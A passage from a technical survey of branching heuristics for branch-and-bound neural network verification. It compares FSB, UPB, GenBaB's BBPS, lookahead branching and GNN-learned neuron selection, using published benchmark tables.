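FSB's fast bounds are suitable for choosing a split, because they only have to rank the candidates correctly, but not for finishing a proof, where the bound on each subproblem has to rise above 0. In another experiment, De Palma and colleagues used the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's bounds to close subproblems as well, with BaBSR's branching rule. The verifier timed out on 66% of the properties on Base, 84% on Wide and 53% on Deep, compared with 20%, 10% and 3% when it used Proximal.

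### Reusing the bounding step instead

FSB's bound check is harder to justify if a single pass can produce a better score. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) tests this with Upper Planet Bias (UPB), a rule that needs one backward pass and doesn't compute bounds for the child subproblems. UPB uses the same formula as BaBSR's backup score, but takes λ from the multipliers that the verifier has just optimized to bound the current subproblem. BaBSR and FSB instead take λ from Wong and Kolter's much looser bound, which can make their estimates unreliable when the verifier's own bounds are tight.

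The comparison used two CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, one for perturbations of 2/255 and one for 8/255. All three rules ran in the same verifier, which used β-CROWN bounds and a time limit of 1,800 seconds. The subproblem counts cover only properties that both UPB and FSB finished.

| Perturbation | Measure | BaBSR | FSB | UPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Mean time | 215.9 s | 127.7 s | 113.4 s |
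| | Mean subproblems | 5,185 | 1,244 | 931 |
| | Timeouts | 11.66% | 6.22% | 5.70% |
| 8/255 | Mean time | 303.8 s | 243.3 s | 237.2 s |
| | Mean subproblems | 6,745 | 795 | 936 |
| | Timeouts | 15.13% | 12.92% | 12.55% |

Both UPB and FSB did far better than BaBSR, which supports De Palma and colleagues' result with a different bounding method and differently trained networks. The order of UPB and FSB is less certain. On the 8/255 network, FSB had smaller trees but a longer average time, which the paper attributes to the time taken by the bound check. However, the percentages correspond to 35 timeouts for FSB and 34 for UPB among 271 images. If each timeout counts as 1,800 seconds, one extra timeout adds 6.6 seconds to the average, which is more than the difference between the two average times.

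On the 2/255 network, FSB timed out on 24 of the 386 images and UPB on 22. UPB also had smaller trees, so its advantage does not come only from having fewer timeouts. The results suggest that choosing neurons by a score based on tight multipliers can work about as well as using a shortlist with looser bounds.

### k-FSB in α-β-CROWN

The verifier α-β-CROWN has a variant of filtered smart branching called k-FSB, in which the user sets the number of candidates. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a MATLAB interface to the verifier, lists a default of three. The number of child bounds per decision depends mainly on this setting rather than on the network's depth.

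According to MathWorks, BaBSR is fast but less accurate, the original FSB is the slowest and most accurate, and k-FSB lies in between. Increasing the number of candidates gives better splits but takes longer. A faster option, "kfsb-intercept-only", may choose worse splits. The intercept is the height of the triangle, so judging by its name, this option probably selects candidates by the backup score alone.

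By default, k-FSB scores a candidate by its worse child, as FSB does. Users can switch to the better child, which MathWorks says can work better on some models. MathWorks gives no measurements for these general recommendations, so a user with an unusual network would need to test the settings.

### GenBaB's shortcut estimate

FSB corrects BaBSR's estimates by computing bounds for a few neurons, while GenBaB, an extension of α-β-CROWN, improves the estimate for every neuron. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB for networks that contain functions other than ReLUs, such as sigmoids, sines and products of two neurons. These functions are curved, so a split does not make them linear, and the best place to split may not be zero.

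The bound propagation with shortcuts (BBPS) heuristic keeps the linear term that BaBSR drops at the split neuron and carries it directly to the network's inputs.

It can do this because CROWN has already expressed limits on each neuron's input z as linear functions of the network's inputs x:

p(x) ≤ z ≤ q(x).

GenBaB stores p and q during the initial verification. To estimate the bound of a child, it does the following:

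1. Replace the split neuron's relaxation with the one that applies in the child, and find the new coefficient of z in the lower bound on f.
2. Replace z with p(x) if the coefficient is positive, or with q(x) if it is negative.
3. Minimize the resulting linear function over the input region.

With A fixed active in the example, the coefficient of z is −1. BBPS replaces z with x₁ + x₂, which can be as large as 2, so it includes the loss that BaBSR leaves out. In deeper networks, this shortcut is an approximation because it skips the layers in between and uses functions stored before any splits.

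Shi and colleagues tested BBPS against a version of BaBSR that they extended to other functions. They used CIFAR-10 networks with 100 properties each, after removing properties that plain CROWN could prove and those with known counterexamples. The time limit was 300 seconds. The table gives the number of properties verified on five of the twelve networks.

| Activation and size | No splitting | Extended BaBSR | BBPS | BBPS with optimized split points |
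|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
| GeLU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

BBPS did better than extended BaBSR on eleven of the twelve networks and slightly worse on the largest GeLU network. In this comparison, both used the same bounding method and split each interval in the middle, so the difference comes from the branching estimate. Choosing better split points helped mainly on the GeLU networks.

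BBPS's advantage over BaBSR almost disappears on ReLUs. On a small convolutional ReLU network, BBPS verified 46.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and BaBSR verified 45.6%, a difference of four images. With the backup score added, both verified 46.2%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the backup score dominates the result and hides BBPS's better estimate. But the backup score alone verified only 45.0%, less than either main score alone, so the combination seems to matter more than the backup score.

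They also compared BBPS with FSB on networks that mix ReLUs with other functions, splitting only the ReLUs. The two rules verified the same number of properties on each of four vision transformers. On ML4ACOPF, a benchmark that checks whether a network's operating plans for power plants satisfy physical constraints, BBPS verified 21 of the 22 properties without a known counterexample and FSB verified 18.

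BBPS may not be the only reason for those three extra properties. GenBaB can also filter candidates as k-FSB does, shortlisting them with BBPS and then computing their bounds. MathWorks lists this filter as off by default, but the ML4ACOPF settings that zhouxingshi published in *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml* turn it on and allow 200 candidates. If the comparison used the same settings, the longer shortlist could explain part of the difference.

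## Simulating more than one split ahead

Filtered smart branching computes bounds only for a candidate split's two children. Lookahead branching simulates a second split inside each child before scoring the candidate, to find splits whose benefit appears only one level deeper.

The idea of simulating more than one split ahead comes from integer programming. Glankwamdee and Linderoth (2006), in *Lookahead Branching for Mixed Integer Programming*, computed bounds for every pair of successive splits. Their rule made a different choice from strong branching at half or more of the nodes on 13 of 16 benchmark problems, but neither rule clearly produced smaller trees. Lookahead reduced one tree from 8,173 subproblems to 5,219 but enlarged another from 16,437 to 20,409.

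A restricted version did better. It ran a partial strong-branching test, kept the three best variables, and briefly ran the linear-programming solver on the four grandchildren of each pair. On 88 problems, it produced smaller trees and took less time than a similarly restricted form of strong branching, although the solver's default rule was still slightly better. The integer-programming solver SCIP includes a rule of this kind. According to Schubert and Gamrath's *branch_lookahead.c*, it looks two levels ahead by default, considering four candidates at the current node and two at each node below.

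Such limits are even more necessary in verification, because testing every pair in a subproblem with 1,300 unstable neurons would require computing about 6.8 million bounds for a single decision.

### The procedure

Davis and colleagues choose a split as follows:

1. Use a fast score to preselect a few unstable neurons.
2. Save the solver's state, fix one candidate active, and propagate the bounds.
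3. In that child, let a fast base heuristic choose one more neuron. Simulate both of its states, propagating the bounds each time.
4. Score the two resulting leaves, restore the solver's state, and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the candidate fixed inactive.
5. Merge the four leaf scores into one score for the candidate.
6. After testing every candidate, split the one with the highest score.

The base heuristic chooses only one neuron to split in each child, so testing each candidate takes six rounds of bound propagation, two for its children and four for its grandchildren. The version in Marabou tests 10 candidates per decision, which takes 60 rounds, and the version in α-β-CROWN tests 15, which takes 90.

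FSB is the special case with a depth of one, applied at every decision. Lookahead branching takes longer per decision, so Davis and colleagues use it only for the top five levels of the tree in Marabou and the first five rounds of splitting in α-β-CROWN. After that, they use the base heuristic or FSB. In Marabou, this limits lookahead to 31 splits per property, near the top of the tree, where choices matter most. Glankwamdee and Linderoth note that a parallel solver has idle processors early in the search, when few subproblems are open.

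α-β-CROWN preselects neurons using BaBSR's scores, while Marabou looks for intervals that are balanced around zero. The published formula for balance selects the neurons with the highest max(u/l, l/u), which reverses the intended order. Both ratios are negative for an unstable neuron, and the larger one is −1 for a balanced interval and close to 0 for a lopsided one. In the example network, A scores −1 and B scores −0.6, so B ranks higher even though A is more balanced. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would correct the order. The mistake may be only in the paper, not in the code.

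### Scoring the leaves and merging the scores

Marabou's score counts neurons that become stable. If a split fixes a neurons in one branch and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

When two splits fix the same total number of neurons, the formula favors the more balanced one. A split that fixes 5 neurons in each branch scores 25/11, or about 2.3, while one that fixes 9 in one branch and 1 in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8. With two levels, the verifier counts fixed neurons at the leaves, applies the formula to each child's two counts, and then applies it again to the two results. If one child's leaves have counts of 5 and 5 and the other's have 9 and 1, the candidate split scores 5/11, or about 0.45.

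This score measures progress toward a network with no unstable neurons, but that progress may not raise the lower bound on f. In the example network, splitting either A or B leaves the other unstable, so both get the same score even though splitting A would finish the proof immediately.

The version in α-β-CROWN measures how much the bounds improve:

S₀ + λ · S₊S₋/(S₊ + S₋ + 1).

S₀ is the candidate's immediate score, and S₊ and S₋ are the scores of its active and inactive branches. λ is a discount factor, unrelated to BaBSR's backward coefficient, and Davis and colleagues set it to 0.5. They describe several quantities the scores could combine, including the width of a neuron's interval and its estimated influence on f, but do not give an exact formula for S₀.

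The second term can change which ReLU the verifier splits. Suppose one candidate has an immediate score S₀ of 1 and branch scores of 2 and 2, while another has S₀ = 1.2 and branch scores of 0.5 and 4. The first candidate's total is 1.4 and the second's is about 1.38, so the verifier picks the first despite its lower S₀.

The 1 in the denominator makes the result depend on the scale of the scores. If every score in this example were ten times smaller, the totals would be about 0.114 and 0.127, and the verifier would pick the second candidate. When scores are well below 1, the product is much smaller than S₀, so the simulated second split has little influence. If the scores are in the units of f, multiplying the network's output by a positive constant could change the tree, even though the property would stay the same.

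### Results in Marabou

Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two of Marabou's heuristics, BaBSR and pseudo-impact. The table shows how many properties each version solved with a limit of 30 minutes per property. NAP properties are defined by patterns of active and inactive neurons, and NN4Sys uses networks from computer systems. The MNIST rows give the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.

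| Benchmark | Properties | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20 × 20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2 × 256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4 × 256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6 × 256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The figure of up to 57% more solved properties in the paper's abstract comes from NAP, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Over all six benchmarks, lookahead raised the total by 3% with BaBSR (to 1,228) and by 2% with pseudo-impact (to 1,201). In four of the twelve comparisons, lookahead produced no gain or a small loss. On the 2 × 256 network, the choice of base heuristic mattered much more than lookahead, since pseudo-impact alone solved 36 more properties than BaBSR with lookahead.

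The size of the NAP gain also depends on the settings. Davis and colleagues varied a parameter labeled "lookahead depth" in their ablation table. NAP solved 47 properties with the reported value of 5, 45 with 10, and 36 with 1, 4, 6 or 8. It beat BaBSR, which solved 30, at every setting, but by only 20% at 4 and 6, the values closest to the reported one.

In the table, "depth" probably means the number of tree levels on which lookahead runs, not the number of splits it simulates. The main experiment is described as simulating two splits, yet its results are exactly those in the row labeled depth 5. Simulating 10 splits ahead would also create 1,024 leaves for every candidate, which is hard to reconcile with the average time of about 5 seconds on the NAP properties solved at depth 10. If this reading is right, the table does not show whether simulating two splits works better than simulating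 one.

Two individual properties show when the extra computation pays off.

| Property | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Time spent on lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, from NAP | 0.22 s | 2.48 s | 2.17 s |
| Hard, from NN4Sys | 537.62 s | 66.14 s | 7.01 s |

On the easy property, lookahead took ten times as long as the entire original search. On the hard property, it took about 11% of the run time, and the run was eight times faster than the original search. Lookahead stops after the top levels, which limits its total time, and that time is easier to make up in a long search.

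### Results against FSB in α-β-CROWN

The comparison in α-β-CROWN is a harder test because FSB already computes bounds for its candidates. The table covers only properties that the verifier proved by branch and bound, and excludes those that a counterexample search or a single bounding step had already settled.

| Network | Solved: FSB | Solved: lookahead | Mean time: FSB | Mean time: lookahead | Reduction in mean time | Reported speedup |
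|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 90 | 90 | 23.34 s | 19.58 s | 16.1% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR10-ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.51 s | 64.27 s | 7.5% | 24.3% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.10 s | 15.08 s | 21.0% | 15.4% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.77 s | 16.54 s | 16.3% | 21.9% |
| CNN-A-Adv | 107 | 107 | 14.77 s | 11.53 s | 21.9% | 16.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.11 s | 22.74 s | 12.9% | 21.0% |

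Lookahead was faster than FSB on all six networks and solved one more property on each of two networks. The reported average speedups range from 15% to 24%, but some seem to be in the wrong rows. The speedup listed for CNN-B-Adv matches the reduction in mean time for CNN-A-Adv, and vice versa, while the one listed for TinyImageNet matches the reduction for CNN-A-Mix. On the two networks where lookahead solved an extra property, its mean time includes that property and FSB's does not, so the reduction may understate the improvement.

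Davis and colleagues also ran lookahead for 1, 5 or 10 rounds before switching to FSB. All three settings solved the same number of properties, and average times differed little. A comparison with the main results suggests that their table of these results swaps the CIFAR100 and CIFAR10-ResNet times. If so, one round gave more than half of the time saving of five rounds on five of the six networks. This supports their decision to concentrate lookahead at the top of the tree.

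It is less clear that the second simulated split caused the gain, because the lookahead version also tests 15 candidates and combines their scores differently from FSB. An experiment with the same 15 candidates and only one simulated split would separate these effects, but Davis and colleagues do not report one.

### Bounds learned from simulated splits

Simulating a split can also produce bounds that remain useful if the verifier splits a different neuron. Every input in the current subproblem belongs to at least one of the candidate's two children, so if a quantity is at least 0.1 in one child and at least 0.3 in the other, it is at least 0.1 throughout the subproblem. The smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds are therefore valid before the split. If the resulting interval for a neuron's input no longer crosses zero, that neuron is stable and never needs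 splitting within the subproblem.

In the example network, fixing A raises the lower bound on f from −0.2 at the root to 0.05 in one child and 0.8 in the other, so f is at least 0.05 over the whole region. If f were the input to a ReLU in a further layer, that ReLU would have looked unstable before the simulation and would now be fixed as active.

When simulating two levels of splits, Davis and colleagues take the loosest bound among each candidate's four leaves, then keep the tightest of these over all candidates. The resulting bounds hold in the current subproblem and everything below it, so those computed at the root hold throughout the search tree.

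On NN4Sys with BaBSR, the learned bounds account for the whole speedup. Lookahead solved the same 80 properties in an average of 114.9 seconds with them and 147.6 seconds without them, compared with 127.1 seconds for BaBSR alone. On NAP, removing the learned bounds did not change the number of properties solved, so the improvement there came from the choice of splits.

Davis and colleagues did not use the learned bounds in α-β-CROWN, arguing that this would be unsound. Narrower intervals can loosen CROWN's bounds in later layers, but a looser bound is still valid. The loosening can, however, violate their theorem's claim that the combined bound is always at least as tight as the original.

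Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, avoided this problem in a verifier that splits input ranges and chooses lower lines by the same rule as CROWN. They stored the parent's bounds for the output and hidden neurons and replaced them only when the child's were tighter.

### Using lookahead only to learn

Information from simulated splits can matter more than the choice of split. Glankwamdee and Linderoth's solver used it to fix variables when a child closed and to add a constraint when two values could not occur together. On one problem, this cut the strong-branching tree from 8,173 subproblems to 163 and the lookahead tree from 5,219 to 31.

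An earlier version of Marabou had a related step, described in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020). It fixed each unstable neuron in the state that looked easier to rule out, then gave the solver two seconds to rule that state out. If the solver succeeded, the neuron had to be in the other state. Among 680 properties, the step raised the number proved from 458 to 463 but lowered the number refuted from 101 to 99. Like lookahead branching, it slowed down easy properties and helped on longer searches.

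Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, extend this approach and leave the choice of splits to the verifier's existing heuristic. Before the search begins, their method fixes every unstable neuron in each state and runs a quick bounding step. It records three kinds of facts, called lemmas when they concern neuron states:

- If a state is impossible, the neuron must be in the other state.
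- If fixing one neuron determines another's state, the method stores the implication, such as "if A is active, C is active".
- The bounds from a neuron's two states combine into bounds that hold before any split.

Davis and Wu use the combined bounds in both α-β-CROWN and Marabou, and prove that these bounds are valid whenever the bounding method is valid. This removes the objection raised in the earlier paper.

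During the search, a SAT solver checks whether the splits made so far contradict the stored implications. If they do, the verifier closes the subproblem without computing a bound. The implications can also let the verifier rule out more subproblems each time it closes one. Suppose it has ruled out any subproblem where neuron A is active, B is inactive and C is active. If A being active forces C to be active, the condition on C is redundant, and the verifier can rule out every subproblem where A is active and B is inactive. When the search proves that more neurons have a fixed state everywhere, the method can repeat the simulations to look for further implications.

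Davis and Wu compared this with recent versions of both verifiers, which already learned from closed subproblems.

| Verifier and benchmark | Proved: before | Proved: with lemmas | Refuted: before | Refuted: with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |
| α-β-CROWN, CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
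| α-β-CROWN, CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| α-β-CROWN, CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 70 | 70 |
| α-β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 43 | 43 |

The method proved more properties on every benchmark, with much larger gains in Marabou than in α-β-CROWN. On SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks, it found 21 fewer counterexamples. Davis and Wu attribute this to the verifier exploring subproblems in a different order, which can delay reaching one that contains a counterexample. In α-β-CROWN, a separate attack found every counterexample before branching began, so the order could not affect how many were found.

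The simulations took 19.2% of the total running time on MNIST in Marabou and at most 6% on the other benchmarks. They take this little time because each one uses a restricted bounding step, such as a single α-CROWN pass with slopes the verifier has already optimized. The check against stored implications closed only about 1% of the subproblems it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α-β-CROWN. Davis and Wu did not switch the components off one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. They also did not combine the lemmas with lookahead branching, so we don't know whether the two improvements would add up.

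## Learning which neuron to split

Researchers derived the formulas for BaBSR, DeepSplit's score and the directional relaxation gap by hand. Another approach is to fit a model to examples of good splits and use the model to choose which neuron to split. Strong branching can supply the examples in advance, so the verifier avoids most of that computation during the search.

Whichever neuron the verifier splits, the two children together cover every input of their parent, so a bad choice by a learned heuristic makes the tree larger but cannot make the proof wrong.

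Several groups had already trained models to imitate strong branching in integer programming. *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021), a survey, notes that verification has received less attention but is similar enough for advances to carry over to it. Lu and Kumar applied imitation to verification. Swisa and Katz instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices using rewards based on the results of those choices.

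### The verified network as a graph

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each node in a graph. It updates each node's embedding using those of the node's neighbors. In Lu and Kumar's heuristic, the graph is the network that the verifier is checking. Every input, every ReLU and the output is a node, and the weights label the edges.

Each node starts with a few features. For a ReLU these are its pre-activation bounds, its bias and the intercept of its upper line, which is the height of its triangle. The rest come from the linear program that bounds the current subproblem. They include the neuron's input and output in the program's solution, and dual values, which measure how much the lower bound would change if a constraint on the neuron moved by one unit. In the example network, A and B have these features at the root:

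| Feature | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| l | −2 | −1.5 |
| u | 2 | 2.5 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.9375 |
| Input in the solution | 0 | 2.5 |
| Output in the solution | 1 | 2.5 |

Solution-aware scoring applies a fixed formula to the last two rows, whereas the GNN's training determines how to combine all the features.

The GNN chooses a split as follows:

1. Set every embedding to a list of 64 zeros.
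2. Go forward through the layers. For each neuron, add up the previous layer's embeddings, multiplied by the connecting weights. Multiply the sum by 0 if the neuron is inactive, by 1 if it is active, and by u/(u−l) if it is unstable. Small trained networks combine the result with the neuron's features to give its new embedding.
3. Go backward through the layers in the same way, using the next layer's embeddings. This pass also multiplies information from the neuron's features by its dual values.
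4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once.
5. Convert each unstable neuron's embedding into a score with another small trained network, and split the neuron with the highest score.

For unstable neurons, the GNN also keeps a second copy of the sum, multiplied by 1 − u/(u−l).

The backward pass resembles BaBSR's, which also uses the network's weights and the factor u/(u−l). BaBSR passes back one number per neuron and applies a fixed formula to it. The GNN passes 64 numbers per neuron, both forward and backward, so it can represent effects that BaBSR leaves out, such as the influence of one neuron on another in the same layer.

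The GNN applies the same small trained networks to every hidden neuron. Its number of parameters therefore does not depend on the size of the network being verified, and a GNN trained on one network can run on another.

### Learning a ranking from strong branching

The relative improvement m of a split is the average fraction of the gap that it closes in its two children. Lu and Kumar divided the candidates in each subproblem into ten classes by m, and trained the GNN to rank higher classes above lower ones. They did not train it to predict m itself because the verifier only has to identify neurons with high values. They grouped neurons into classes because they saw no benefit in ranking neurons with nearly equal values, and thought that doing so might harm training.

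If g(i) is the GNN's score for neuron i, the loss for one subproblem is

(1/K) Σ max(0, 1 − (g(j) − g(i))),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which j belongs to a higher class than i, and K is the number of such pairs. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better neuron's score is ahead by at least 1. In the example network, m is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. If the GNN scored them 0.7 and 0.4, the loss would be 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and training would push the scores further apart.

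Lu and Kumar collected their data on Base, the smallest of their three CIFAR-10 networks. They picked 565 images and a random wrong label for each. They set the size of each perturbation by binary search, with BaBSR and an 800-second limit, which gave mostly easy properties. Of these properties, 430 produced 17,958 training samples and the rest 5,923 validation samples.

Each sample is one subproblem in which strong branching tested a subset of the unstable neurons, including at least 5% of every layer. For a quarter of the properties that did not time out, strong branching ran the whole search. For the others, BaBSR or a similarly fast rule made between 0 and 10 splits before strong branching labeled the next subproblem, and these steps repeated until there were about 20 samples. The data covered many properties and several stages of the search without the need to build hundreds of complete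 strong-branching trees.

On the validation samples, the GNN chose correctly 83.1% of the time. Lu and Kumar count a choice as correct if m is above 0.9. Taken literally, this would require a split that nearly closes both children, which is rarely available high in a large tree. The threshold may instead be relative to the best candidate's value.

### Trees about half the size of BaBSR's

The main experiment changed only the branching rule. Both verifiers solved the same kind of linear program with Gurobi and computed pre-activation bounds in the same way. Lu and Kumar classed a Base property as easy if BaBSR took up to 800 seconds on it, medium if it took up to 2,400, and hard if it took longer. The time limit was one hour on Base and two hours on Wide and Deep.

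Jaeckle, Lu and Kumar (2021) report the same experiment in *Neural Network Branch-and-Bound for Neural Network Verification*, differing only in BaBSR's timeout rates on Wide and Deep. The 2020 version lists no timeouts on these networks, but the later one gives 20.1% for Wide and 9.2% for Deep. The table uses the later figures, which are more plausible because the 2020 version also reports that BaBSR timed out on 11.1% of a random sample from each network.

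| Properties | BaBSR: branches | GNN: branches | BaBSR: time | GNN: time | BaBSR: timeouts | GNN: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy (467) | 579 | 286 | 545 s | 273 s | 0% | 0.2% |
| Base, medium (773) | 1,405 | 583 | 1,370 s | 592 s | 0% | 0.4% |
| Base, hard (426) | 2,494 | 995 | 3,128 s | 1,577 s | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Wide (300) | 843 | 387 | 4,137 s | 2,368 s | 20.1% | 12.7% |
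| Deep (250) | 417 | 209 | 4,016 s | 2,309 s | 9.2% | 4.8% |

The GNN reduced the number of branches by 50% to 60% in every row. Average time fell by 50% to 57% on Base and by 43% on the two larger networks. Branch counts cover only properties that every method solved, while average times cover all properties.

On the medium properties, the geometric mean number of branches fell by 66% and the geometric mean time fell by 68%. The geometric mean gives long searches less weight, so a few extreme cases do not explain the gain.

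"Branches" in this table probably means subproblems rather than splits. Jaeckle and colleagues label the same numbers "subdomains". On easy properties, each branch took just under a second, which is close to the average of 1.1 seconds for one linear program, whereas a split would have needed two linear programs. The percentage reductions are nearly the same under either reading.

Running time followed tree size so closely because the GNN chose each split quickly. It took 0.02 seconds per decision on Base, 0.03 on Wide and 0.08 on Deep, less than 2% of the time needed to solve one linear program on the same network.

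Lu and Kumar trained the model only on Base, so the results on Wide and Deep also show that it transfers to larger networks. This saves training time, because labels take longer to compute on larger networks. However, the test changed little besides width and depth, since all three networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were trained with the same robust-training method.

### When the GNN's choice gains little

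One poor split tends to lead to another, so Lu and Kumar's verifier checks each decision after bounding the two children. If m is below 0.2, the verifier uses BaBSR to choose another neuron, bounds the two children of that split, and keeps the split with the higher m.

On average, BaBSR supplied 6.6% of the decisions on Base, 5.0% on Wide and 3.6% on Deep, but it supplied 65.3% for one Base property. The check normally requires no additional linear programs, because the verifier needs the child subproblems' bounds anyway. Each call to BaBSR adds at most two linear programs.

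The check catches only very weak splits. In the example network, a GNN that chose B would pass with m = 0.5, even though A finishes the proof and B does not.

Lu and Kumar argue that the GNN accounts for most of the improvement, since removing it leaves plain BaBSR. But plain BaBSR also lacks the fallback check, which lets the GNN verifier compare two candidates when the first does badly. Giving BaBSR a second candidate under the same rule would have separated the two effects. The GNN verifier rarely fell back, which suggests that the check had a modest effect on most properties, though a single correction near the root could avoid many subproblems.

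The verifier can also use these corrections to adjust the GNN during the search. When BaBSR's neuron h beats the GNN's choice n, the fine-tuning loss is

g(n) − g(h) + γ,

where γ is 1 if h's relative improvement is more than 0.1 higher, and 0 otherwise. One small gradient step then lowers the score of n and raises that of h. Lu and Kumar added γ to strengthen the correction for large mistakes. As written, though, it does not depend on the GNN's parameters, so it changes the value of the loss but not its gradient.

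To avoid adjusting too readily, the verifier makes a change only after the same failed decision has occurred at least twice. Fine-tuning cut average time by a further 23% on the easy properties, 6% on the medium ones, 13% on the hard ones, 8% on Wide and 4% on Deep. It produced smaller trees on 61.5% of the Base properties, so the improvement was far from consistent.

### Removing the linear program's features

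A verifier that solves linear programs gets the solution and dual values without extra computation, but one based on bound propagation may not have them. Lu and Kumar trained a second GNN without these features and tested it on 260 Base properties.

| Average branches | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 641 | 1,504 | 1,931 |
| GNN without LP features | 441 | 721 | 968 |
| Full GNN | 319 | 529 | 773 |

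The reduced GNN kept 62% of the full model's improvement over BaBSR on easy properties and about 80% on the others, so much of the advantage comes from bounds, weights and biases, which are quick to obtain. But the full GNN's trees were 20% to 28% smaller than the reduced one's. This is consistent with the results for solution-aware scores, where knowing the relaxed solution helped locate the error.

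No method timed out on any of these properties, although BaBSR had timed out on 41% of the full hard set. The sample therefore seems to contain only properties that BaBSR could solve, and it does not show how the reduced GNN performs on harder ones.

A GPU verifier can supply dual values from its own bounding method, but this takes extra computation. When De Palma and colleagues compared the GNN with filtered smart branching, they also ran their solver to compute an upper bound on the relaxed output in every subproblem, partly to give the GNN more dual information.

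### Where the model fails to transfer

Lu and Kumar repeated the experiment on three MNIST networks, with a new GNN trained on 18,231 samples from the smallest.

| MNIST network | BaBSR: branches | GNN: branches | BaBSR: time | GNN: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,226 ReLUs) | 2,659 | 1,550 | 878 s | 623 s |
| Wide (4,804 ReLUs) | 400 | 323 | 1,888 s | 1,526 s |
| Deep (5,196 ReLUs) | 212 | 144 | 1,895 s | 1,189 s |

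The gains were smaller than on CIFAR-10, with 42%, 19% and 32% fewer branches. On Base, the integer-programming method MIPplanet was faster than both, at 411 seconds. But it timed out on 99% of the Wide properties and 83% of the Deep ones, so learned branching was more useful on the larger networks.

The GNN trained on CIFAR-10 did not transfer to MNIST. Lu and Kumar tried it on 20 random properties of the MNIST Base network, and BaBSR did better on every one. They attribute this to differences between the two sets of images, which affect the GNN indirectly through the bounds, weights and linear-programming solutions it uses as features.

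The features may also depend on how each network's inputs are encoded. Rescaling the inputs can change a neuron's bias without changing the effect of splitting it, as in the example network. A GNN trained with one encoding might learn to use the bias in a way that fails with another. Lu and Kumar did not test this explanation.

Lu and Kumar state that their method assumes the data, the features and the bounding method stay the same when the trained model is used on another network. A user who changes any of these will probably need to retrain the model.

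Selecting the test properties with BaBSR may have put BaBSR at a disadvantage, as in the comparison with filtered smart branching. This is clearest in the medium set, which contains only properties that took BaBSR between 800 and 2,400 seconds.

Jaeckle and colleagues partly addressed the concern with a test that used the same perturbation size for every image. They ran 100 properties on Base at each of four sizes, and their learned verifier solved more properties than a BaBSR-based verifier at every size. But their verifier also learned how to compute bounds, so the test does not isolate the effect of the choice of splits.

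### Learning the bounds as well

Jaeckle and colleagues added a second GNN that helps compute the lower bound. Their bounding method adjusts dual variables. Standard methods improve these variables by following a gradient-like direction for hundreds of steps. The bounding GNN instead proposes a direction at each step, so 100 steps can replace 500. Any values of the dual variables give a valid lower bound, so a bad proposal can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. If the result does not improve enough on the parent's bound, the verifier returns to the standard method.

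They then retrained the branching GNN with these faster bounds and combined the two. The table gives averages with a one-hour limit per property.

| Branching and bounding | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, Gurobi | 1,588 s | 2,918 s | 3,007 s |
| Branching GNN, Gurobi | 753 s | 1,818 s | 1,967 s |
| BaBSR, standard dual method | 277 s | 624 s | 242 s |
| BaBSR, bounding GNN | 220 s | 514 s | 215 s |
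| Branching GNN, bounding GNN | 131 s | 269 s | 76 s |

The last two rows show that, with fast bounds, learned branching reduced average time by 40% on Base, 48% on Wide and 65% on Deep, and average tree size by 42%, 43% and 51%. Learned branching therefore remained useful when solving linear programs was no longer the bottleneck.

Replacing Gurobi had a larger effect on running time than replacing BaBSR. On Base, BaBSR with the standard dual method visited about 14 times as many subproblems as the branching GNN with Gurobi, but finished in little more than a third of the time. Part of this speedup came from hardware, since the dual methods had a GPU and four processor cores for each run, while BaBSR with Gurobi had one core.

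The time saved by the branching GNN also varied between samples. On 100 Base properties from the 2020 verification competition, the GNN with Gurobi averaged 1,795 seconds versus 2,367 for BaBSR, a 24% reduction compared with 53% on the full Base set. BaBSR timed out on 36% of the competition properties and the GNN on 33%, so the time limit reduced any measured difference between them.

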